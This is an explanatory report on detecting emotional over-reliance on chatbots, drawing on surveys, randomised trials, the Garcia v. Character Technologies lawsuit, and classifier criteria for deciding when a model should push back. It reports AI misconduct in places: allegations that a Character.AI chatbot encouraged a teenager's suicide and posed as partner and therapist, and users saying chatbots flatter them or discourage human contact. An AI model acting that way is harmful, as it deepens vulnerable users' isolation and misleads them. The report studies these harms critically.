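# Detecting Emotional Over-Reliance on Chatbots and Deciding Whether a Model Should Push Back

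## What the risk is and what a chatbot could do about it

Emotional over-reliance on a chatbot is dependence on it for comfort or judgement that has become compulsive, crowds out other people, or interferes with the person's independence or duties. It usually grows slowly, so a single conversation shows only part of it. For example, a user might write, "Honestly, I'd rather talk to you than to anyone I know," and the chatbot might thank them and ask how their day went.

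Those two lines are not enough to tell whether anything is wrong. The user may be a nurse who has just finished a shift while everyone else is asleep, or a widower whose children phone on Sundays and who likes some company during the week. The user may be joking after the chatbot repaired a spreadsheet. Or the user may be a student who stopped answering friends in September and now spends four hours a night in this chat. All of them could write the same sentence, and the information that distinguishes the student is in earlier messages or outside the chat. A declaration of devotion may also belong to a character in a story. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 155 transcripts donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika, and set aside 41 of them as pure role-play.

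OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) presents a very similar exchange as a model of good behaviour. A user remarks that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The reply thanks them, explains that the chatbot is there to add to what other people give, not replace it, and ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. That question matters most because the answer could begin to distinguish the nurse from the student.

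### Terms

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort, support or help in managing feelings. It is not harmful in itself, and people rely on friends, diaries and radio programmes in much the same way. It is harder to say when it becomes over-reliance. In research on AI-assisted decisions, over-reliance has a fairly clear meaning: accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Comfort has no wrong answer in that sense, and setting a limit on quantity would require someone to decide how much comfort from a machine is too much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore define emotional over-reliance as reliance that is compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy. For example, the user cannot stop, goes mainly to the chatbot when upset, or hands it decisions that matter. Hours of use are a poor test of this, because a heavy user may be perfectly well while a lighter user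 is over-reliant.

Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot, which may or may not come with over-reliance. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts trace these bonds to basic features of the software: its human-like manner, its capacity for long conversations and its memory for personal details. A service's closure can show how strong the bonds were. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Such grief is good evidence of attachment but much weaker evidence that the attachment had been doing harm.

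Social withdrawal means reducing contact with other people. Chatbot use may be a cause of it, a result of it, or neither. For example, someone who moves to a new city will see friends less and may well talk to a chatbot more, and the move explains both.

A companion chatbot is one that a company built, or a user set up, to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Character.AI and Replika offer companion chatbots. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general assistants, but many people use them for the same purpose.

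A classifier is software that assigns a message, a conversation or a user to a category. Here it is often a language model working from written criteria. A classifier's precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. If 100 of 10,000 users are over-reliant and a classifier flags 200 users, 80 of them correctly, its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. Looser criteria would catch more of the 100 but also flag more of the other 9,900.

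How often a detector's flags are correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the sign is really present. OpenAI compares its problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a test that is right 99% of the time will find 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 9,999 who are healthy. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Those rates are low enough to make the comparison fair.

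Pushback is any reply, from a gentle question to a refusal, that questions or declines to support a user's belief, plan or dependence on the chatbot. Redirection encourages the user to turn to other people or to professional help. OpenAI's sample reply does a little of both. Escalation goes beyond the model's reply, for example by involving a human reviewer or alerting a parent. Sycophancy is the opposite tendency, to agree with or flatter the user when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interests.

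### Acute danger and slow dependence

Chatbot safeguards began mostly with acute danger, above all suicide. In October 2025, OpenAI described its safety measurements for suicide and self-harm as longstanding. It added emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models only then, along with psychosis, mania and other emergencies that do not involve suicide.

In an acute case, a single message can reveal the risk. A user states a plan to die or, in another of OpenAI's examples, writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model has to respond at once, and there is broad agreement that it should first stay calm, avoid confirming any delusion, give a crisis line number, and point the user to a doctor or a trusted person. Most model safety tests suit such cases because they present a dangerous prompt and score the reply.

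A test of that kind misses dependence that builds slowly. If the student from the opening mentions a party and says it sounds tiring, the chatbot might answer that a quiet night in is fine. Nothing is wrong with that as a single reply, and a friend might have written it. But if the student has not gone to any social events in between, the tenth such reply in a month helps keep them at home. This is Nguyen and colleagues' main argument for judging patterns across conversations rather than single responses.

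Excluding role-play, their data covered 114 conversations from 110 adults. At least one behaviour related to over-reliance occurred in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' turns, so a reviewer who read one user message at random would see no sign about nine times out of ten. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations, or about 12 of them. The participants used companion chatbots and had agreed to share their chats, so these percentages are weak evidence about users of general assistants. The gap between signs and harm is the more useful finding, because it means that a system that treated every sign as harm would be wrong most of the time.

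The two risks also differ in timing. When a user is suicidal, a delay may lead to a death. With dependence, there is time to ask questions and see whether a pattern develops, but because there is no deadline, it is easy never to act. OpenAI also notes that some people show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance, so the two groups of users overlap.

### How many people use chatbots this way

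Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots. Far fewer had used one for emotional support or advice (10%) or companionship (4%) than to search for information (42%), according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 20% of adults under 30 had used chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over.

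Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and their parents, in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI*. Of the teenagers, 12% had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites another national survey, by the Rithm Project, in which 18% of teenagers used AI for personal and relational support.

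Much higher numbers also circulate, but they mostly come from broader questions. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a spring 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. But only a third of the teenage users came for social interaction or relationships, a category that included conversation practice and role-play, according to MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*.

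The same thing happens with adults. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". Its definition includes anyone who had used a language model for amusement in the past six months, and 66% of the group had done so. Counting only narrower uses gives estimates close to Pew's. A fifth of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had used AI when lonely, and 32% of the group, or about 9% of adult internet users, had used it to discuss their feelings.

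In the Elon survey, 11% of these companion users said they would rather talk with AI than with friends or family, while 59% preferred friends and family and 27% valued both about equally. Companion users make up 27% of adult internet users, so the 11% who prefer AI are roughly 3% of adult internet users, and a widely used chatbot will often receive remarks like the one in the invented opening exchange. A fifth of the companion users had asked an AI whether their own use was healthy or dependent. Thirty-five per cent said that the chatbot agrees with them too much at times, and 6% said that it sometimes discourages them from talking with other people. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. General assistants account for most of this use, so rules that covered only companion apps would miss most of these conversations.

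The widest recent survey of young people is a November 2026 study by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of the respondents, who were aged 15 to 22 and lived in 16 countries, had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier on average, but the researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. About 93% of respondents had at least one close friend they saw in person, so for most of them AI companionship cannot have replaced friendship entirely. The survey covered 15,925 people, but in 14 of the 16 countries they came from online panels that were not random samples (*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s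 mental health debate*, 2026). The 33% is therefore a rough figure, and it counts anyone who has used AI as a companion, however briefly.

Emotional use of chatbots looks less common when researchers count messages instead of people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. This is consistent with the surveys, since someone who has sought comfort from a chatbot twice in a year is counted as a user in a survey but accounts for very few of the messages in a log.

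In June 2026, 39% of US adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought they do more to help, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. Adults under 30, the heaviest users of chatbots for emotional support, were also the most pessimistic, with 49% expecting more hurt than help.

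### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known legal case in this field involves both attachment that grew slowly and acute danger. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

Garcia alleged that her son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, withdrew from his offline activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner. According to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*, she also alleged that a chatbot prompted him to kill himself. *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) reports her lawyers' argument that the service had few if any mechanisms to protect him or to notify an adult about how often he used it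 and what the conversations contained. They also argued that the chatbot passed itself off as a friend, a partner and even a psychotherapist. If the allegations are right, he showed signs of withdrawal before his death, and nobody who could have helped was told about them.

They remain allegations, because the case settled before trial and no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the federal court in Florida then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, to reopen the case.

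Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the suit set off a wave of similar litigation. On 12 October 2026 the company announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In its notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company described a court-supervised sale and warned that the platform, which was still running at the time, would close if no suitable buyer appeared. If it closes, its users will lose access to their chatbots, as Soulmate's users did.

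### From a sign to its effect on the person

Any attempt by a chatbot or its developer to address over-reliance has to go through five stages: sign, detection, decision, response and effect. The student who has stopped seeing friends can serve as an example.

The sign is anything revealing in the student's messages, such as a third cancelled plan or a remark about not sleeping. Some students never mention such things, so there is nothing to detect. Either the model detects the sign as it reads the conversation, or a separate classifier does, perhaps by looking across several weeks of chats. The model or its operator must then decide whether the evidence justifies a response, since the user who seems to be the student may be the nurse. The response might be a question about the cancelled plan, a suggestion to call a particular friend, a reminder to take a break or, in a grave case, escalation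 to a person. The effect is what happens to the student afterwards. They may call the friend, or they may feel judged and switch to a chatbot that asks no questions.

If any link fails, the others don't help. A tactful reply is wasted on the wrong person, and an accurate classifier is no use if the message that follows drives the user away. It is also easy to mistake evidence about one link for evidence about another. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut replies that fell short of its own guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%. That figure measures the replies, not their effects on users. Finding out whether the people who received the better replies went on to see more of their friends would require following those people.

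## What trials show about chatbot use, loneliness and dependence

Surveys like Gallup's can show that people who use chatbots for company are lonelier on average, but not whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Since 2023, researchers have run trials that assign people to use a chatbot, or to use different kinds of chatbot, and measure what changes. In general, a conversation relieves loneliness for a short time, but a few weeks of brief daily use leave average loneliness about the same, and users can grow more attached to the chatbot over those weeks.

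### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes with three kinds of conversation. The modes were text, a neutral voice, and an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Some participants could discuss anything they liked. Others received a personal prompt each day, such as to reflect on what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

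The outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (including distress when separated from it), and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences).

Two versions of the results are in circulation. The March 2025 abstract reported that voice at first appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage faded among heavy users. The abstract of the later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. The later version should replace the earlier one, so the trial is not good evidence that voice protects people.

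Another weakness of the earlier analysis is that it compared voice users with text users who had spent the same amount of time, even though the mode itself changed how long people used the chatbot. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore keener than most of the text group, but six minutes was ordinary for the engaging voice. Matching on time compares keen text users with average voice users, which undoes part of the randomisation.

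In both versions, participants who used the chatbot more did worse. In the March analysis, those who spent more time per day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The associations were small, and they do not show that the extra time caused these outcomes, because participants chose it themselves and their reasons for doing so may also explain why they did worse. They were told to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and averaged 5.32, but one participant averaged nearly 28.

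A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might well talk to ChatGPT for longer in the third and be lonelier in the fourth, even if the conversations had helped. The researchers adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, but that doesn't account for anything that happened during the month. The problem is worse for dependence, because people who feel they need the chatbot will use it more. To find out what heavy use does, a trial would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

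The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Across all nine groups, loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both declines.

The topic of conversation did seem to affect whether participants preferred to talk about personal issues with a human or with an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same trial, preference for humans fell by 10.3% over the 28 days and preference for AI rose by 11.6% among those assigned to personal conversations. With open-ended conversations the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%, and with impersonal ones there was hardly any change. The larger figures therefore describe people who discussed their lives with ChatGPT every day because a study told them to, not ChatGPT users in general.

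Because the topics were assigned at random, this is better evidence of cause than the finding about heavy use. Shi and colleagues think that people often receive comfort from a chatbot by accident, for example when they ask for help with a tense email and end up venting about a colleague, and that a good experience makes them more likely to return to the AI the next time they are upset. That is plausible, but as they acknowledge, people may not act on a stated preference. After a month of personal prompts, confiding in an AI may just seem less strange. The later analysis found no significant difference between the groups in participants' contact with other people, though a change too small to detect is possible.

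### Making a model warmer or colder

The MIT and OpenAI team used written instructions to set the manner of its chatbot's voices. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, instead changed the model's internal activations, which let them vary its manner by degrees.

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a second list of numbers, a steering vector, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses feelings, claims experiences it cannot have had, reveals more about "itself" over time and signals that it is invested in the relationship. The researchers then added a multiple of the vector to the activations:

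h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activations, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. At λ = +1 it is at its warmest and most relationship-seeking, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal and avoids any relationship. The trial used five versions across this range. Users can often override a written instruction through what they type in the chat, but a change to the activations is much harder to override this way. In a calibration study with 297 people, relationship-seeking rose steadily with the dose and the replies stayed coherent.

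In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model could remember earlier chats. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

The warm versions increased attachment. People who had a warm version (any λ above zero) scored higher on 100-point scales than people who had a cold one: 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended, 10 on feeling understood, about 3 on reliance (wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice), and 6 on intention to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at moderate warmth, around λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = +1, perhaps because people are put off by an AI that is too effusive about its feelings. Kirk and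 colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to λ = 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to neutral.

Enjoyment of the warm versions, however, fell relative to the cold ones. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it, and people with severe addictions keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild form of this in each participant and found that 23% became sadder about conversations ending while liking the model less, which they call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate is one extra person for every 11 when emotional conversations with a warm version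 are compared with political conversations with a cold one.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. A small rise in sadness together with a small fall in enjoyment is enough to qualify, even if the person hasn't lost control of their use or neglected anyone. The warm versions also started with higher ratings, so their ratings had more room to fall. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The trial shows convincingly that a model's manner can produce attachment, but four weeks of short weekday chats could not settle whether that attachment would have become over-reliance. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarises a five-week study of 149 people by Chandra and colleagues, in which those encouraged to use chatbots socially became more attached to them but not more dependent.

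Kirk and colleagues found that the warm versions had almost no effect on wellbeing compared with the cold ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) for social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. These intervals are narrow enough to make large effects in either direction unlikely at this level of use. People felt a little better right after talking to a warm version, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

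Participants who spent the month discussing emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional group ended at about the same level as these people, while the policy group had improved. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who talked about feelings missed a benefit they might have gotten from something else. This explanation is tentative because they did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

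### From fifteen minutes to three weeks

Nearly all of these comparisons are between one way of using a chatbot and another. A few smaller trials have included other ways a lonely person might spend an evening.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, gave paid online workers 15 minutes to chat with an AI companion, chat with another person, watch YouTube or do nothing. Another group chatted with an AI they believed was human. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after the AI companion and from 38.4 to 31.3 after the human, and rose from 41.2 to 46.1 after doing nothing. The fall after YouTube, from 31.9 to 28.8, was not statistically significant. People also underestimated how much the AI companion would reduce their loneliness.

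The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the acknowledged AI and 37 watching YouTube, so the size of the chatbot's advantage over YouTube is uncertain. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding one confusing question, but the results held when they included them. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3 that is now very old. The model's age is no reason to doubt that the relief was real, since a newer model would probably make better company.

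De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to an AI companion every day for a week. In the abstract of the 2024 working paper, they wrote that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", but in the abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), they describe "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". The later wording doesn't imply a lasting reduction, because a chatbot could relieve loneliness every evening and leave the person just as lonely the next morning.

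A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) found much the same thing. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, chatted with "Sam", an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling. But after two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, and chatting with Sam had reduced loneliness no more than journaling had. Li notes in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that the researchers preregistered the study, so they could not choose the analysis after seeing the data.

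Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students were more likely to offer support in return when talking to a person. Li thinks the chatbot conversations may have lacked this chance to give support. A more ordinary explanation is that a fellow first-year student may turn up in the same lecture or become an actual friend, and a chatbot cannot. This would also help explain why a human stranger did no better than an AI in the 15-minute experiment, where the two people had no reason to expect to meet again.

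The longest trial with a non-AI comparison lasted three weeks. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day, and 155 finished, 78 in one group and 77 in the other. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or self-reported effects on relationships. A trial of this size had a good chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, but could easily have missed a smaller one. The result makes large effects of light use unlikely and agrees with that of the much bigger trial by Kirk and colleagues.

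One difference was that the Replika users were more likely, after one week and again after two, to say that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. This difference had disappeared by day 21. It might mean that the chatbot made them want more contact with people, or that it left them wanting something it could not provide.

Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the chatbot, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing the games. This is mildly reassuring about how habit-forming companions are for most people. It also shows a limit of all these trials, which is that most people assigned a companion chatbot did not want one and drop it when the payments stop. Clinicians and parents worry about people who chose the chatbot themselves and kept using it, and the studies of those people are mainly observational.

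### Which comes first

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia over a year. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use.

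The effect seemed to run in both directions. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so one would expect chatbots to affect passing feelings of isolation first.

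That may be right, but the evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is clearly stronger. It appeared on both measures, while the evidence that chatbots increase loneliness depends on a single survey question. Because the study measured use before loneliness, the later loneliness cannot have caused the earlier use. Something else could still drive both, such as a depression that deepens over the year and makes a person first talk to a chatbot more and then feel more alone. The study asked about major events such as moving house or a break-up, which covers some of the obvious possibilities. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

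In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used the companion service Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were more likely to use the service for companionship, and people who used it for companionship had lower wellbeing. This difference in wellbeing was about as large as the one between single people and those in a relationship.

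This does not show that companionship with a chatbot lowers wellbeing, although Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests it might. Zhang and colleagues surveyed each person only once and say they cannot establish cause. Their wellbeing score also averaged six questions, three of them about loneliness, social support and belonging, so a lonely person would have scored low before ever opening the app.

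Their more useful finding is that having few confidants went with low wellbeing to much the same degree whether or not people used the chatbot for companionship. If chatbots made up for missing friends, this link should have been weaker among people who used them for company. Although it comes from a single survey, the result is evidence against the hope that companion chatbots can substitute for friends.

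Researchers at Aalto University in Finland used public Reddit posts to look for causal effects of using Replika. According to the university's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, they compared the language of nearly 2,000 Replika users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app, and compared these users with similar people who did not use it. The users' posts came to contain more signals of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. The university presents this as causal evidence. However, the team also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, many of whom had started during a period of grief, loneliness or relationship breakdown. If people download Replika as their lives are getting worse, their posts will show more distress afterwards whatever the app does, and matching them with non-users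 on their earlier posts can only partly correct for that.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment, taking AI away, and gave the result in their paper's title: *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. If people socialize more when they stop using AI, then some of their use had been replacing time with other people.

There is good evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots and weaker evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier. For the student who stopped answering friends in September, the two effects could form a loop. An evening with the chatbot relieves the loneliness, which makes it easier to skip the next party, and skipping parties leaves more lonely evenings to fill. A 15-minute experiment would detect only the relief. A month-long trial would probably miss the loop too, because most of its participants are not skipping parties.

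### Who is most at risk

Several findings link dependence to treating the chatbot as a person or a confidant. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially drawn to it, were more dependent on it and had more problematic use. Dependence after one week, when it was first measured, also strongly predicted dependence at the end of the month. This suggests that over-reliance may be detectable early, although most scores were close to the bottom of the scale.

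Among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, those who disclosed more about themselves had lower wellbeing. More intensive use was linked to higher wellbeing among other users, but not in this group. These differences between the groups are based on only about 130 companionship users, and they disappeared when the researchers instead identified companionship users by how people described their chatbots. Across the whole sample, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher wellbeing, and the link was stronger for those with few close friends. A detector that flagged isolated people based only on long hours of use would therefore flag many who seem to be doing comparatively well.

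The trials give little support to the idea that psychologically vulnerable people are affected more. Guingrich and Graziano compared the 31 Replika users who scored worse on loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures with the other 47, and found no significant difference in how much they said the chatbot affected their social lives. With only 31 people in the vulnerable group, the trial could have missed a real difference. How much people wanted company when the trial began was a stronger predictor. Those who wanted it more saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, though mostly good ones.

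The most worrying users are largely missing from this research. The trials asked participants to use a chatbot for five to 15 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged less than half an hour a day, while the student spends four hours a night with the chatbot. The trials also recruited only adults or university students, so they cannot show how a companion affects a 14-year-old. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that it remains unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. She and her colleagues at UBC Psychology think a chatbot could be more useful to an isolated elderly person than it was to their students, who had many other people on campus to talk to.

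## Signs of over-reliance and withdrawal, and how they differ from ordinary use

Researchers running the trials could ask participants how dependent they felt. A chatbot, or someone reviewing its logs, usually has only the text of the conversations, and needs a definition precise enough to apply to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and a group of university researchers have each published one. Under all three, heavy use and warm feelings can be harmless, but the definitions differ on what counts as over-reliance, so a message that is harmless under one can be a warning sign under another.

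### Three working definitions

OpenAI's definition is the shortest. Its example of concerning use is a person who shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A user could adore ChatGPT without meeting this definition if the attachment hadn't harmed the rest of their life. But a conversation rarely shows whether it has. The user in OpenAI's sample exchange expresses a preference for AIs but mentions no harm. OpenAI trains the model to respond to such remarks anyway, so in practice a hint of exclusivity is enough to prompt a gentle reply.

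Anthropic's criteria are much longer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the chatbot might lead people into false beliefs or into decisions that do not reflect their own values. They thought attachment, reliance and vulnerability might make this more likely, and wrote instructions for a language model to rate each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

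These instructions define reliance by what happens when the AI is unavailable. A user with mild reliance has the chatbot check every important email and worries all day after sending one unchecked. A user with moderate reliance comes back three times in a day about a conflict with their boss because nothing else calms them down. A user with severe reliance cannot choose lunch without asking the chatbot.

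Attachment concerns the user's feelings about the AI and their sense of self. It is mild when a user looks forward to chatting with the AI over a cup of tea. It is moderate when a user is telling a friend about a problem and thinks halfway through that they should be telling the AI instead. At the severe level, users no longer know which thoughts are their own, or are in love with the AI and feel devastated when a reply is neutral. Vulnerability describes the person's circumstances, such as bereavement, illness or abuse, and someone can be severely vulnerable without being attached to the chatbot.

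The written exclusions may be the most useful part, because without them a classifier would probably flag almost anyone who talked through a divorce. Telling the chatbot even very personal details about a trauma, a debt or a failing marriage does not count as attachment unless the user also expresses a need for the AI itself. Long conversations, gratitude and frequent use do not count as reliance.

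The criteria are not entirely consistent. One example of moderate reliance is a person with chronic anxiety who uses the AI three or four times a week, sees a therapist, has a supportive partner, and can get through an anxious episode without the AI when necessary, though it takes longer. Elsewhere, the instructions list other sources of support and the ability to cope alone as reasons for a lower rating, so two careful people could rate this user differently.

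Nguyen and colleagues took a third approach in their Taxonomy of Relational Risks. They reviewed research on companion chatbots, kept 44 papers, and identified 14 behaviours in them that an annotator can mark message by message. They list 35 harms separately. They look for signs of over-reliance in behaviours that recur and combine. No single behaviour establishes it, and they set no threshold.

The three sources would classify the remark "Honestly, I'd rather talk to you than to anyone I know" differently. Under OpenAI's definition, it suggests exclusive attachment but shows no harm to the user. It resembles Anthropic's examples of moderate attachment, but it would not count as reliance because the user doesn't mention how they cope without the AI. In the taxonomy, it is probably an exclusivity claim, which is one of 14 behaviours and is not evidence of harm.

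### The fourteen behaviours

The 14 behaviours fall roughly into five groups. The table shows how many times each occurred in the 114 donated conversations that were not pure role-play, and how many of them contained it.

| Group | Behaviour | Times found | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confiding | Shares private life | 608 | 35 |
| Confiding | Treats the chatbot as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
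| Confiding | Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for comfort or closeness | 178 | 16 |
| Emotional dependence | Changes mood in response to its replies | 32 | 9 |
| Emotional dependence | Tries to stop and keeps returning | 1 | 1 |
| Giving up judgement | Lets it decide what feelings mean or what to do | 87 | 13 |
| Giving up judgement | Makes it part of their identity | 26 | 3 |
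| Replacing people | Says it is better than, or unlike, any person | 16 | 5 |
| Replacing people | Says it fills a gap in human company | 7 | 4 |
| Replacing people | Says they need other people less | 5 | 5 |
| Distress about the bond | Is upset when it drops its expected role | 42 | 8 |
| Distress about the bond | Fears losing it or seeing it change | 27 | 2 |
| Distress about the bond | Feels hurt or rejected by it | 24 | 6 |

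A user who writes "My parents have been fighting, and it's been really hard on me" is confiding in the chatbot. An emotionally dependent user also wants comfort from the chatbot in particular. One man repeatedly took his stress and negative thoughts to a chatbot called Psychologist and, after it gave him some useful advice, said he would return for more.

A woman who had been discussing her boyfriend with a chatbot gave up some of her judgement when she told it, "If we break up and everything goes badly, I'll hold you responsible." A user who is replacing people with a chatbot might write that they stopped ringing their friends once they had it. The last group includes a man who told Replika that his wife was cheating on him. When it replied by asking his name, he angrily demanded that it pretend to be human for once.

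The most common behaviours are also the weakest evidence. Sharing private life and treating the chatbot as a companion make up 62% of instances, and Anthropic's exclusions would remove much of the private sharing. The 63.2% of conversations that contained at least one behaviour therefore include many fairly ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues themselves warn that treating a chatbot as a companion is weak evidence of risk unless it occurs alongside dependence, deference, exclusivity or distress. This behaviour is also hard for software to recognise, because affection for a chatbot looks much like everyday friendliness.

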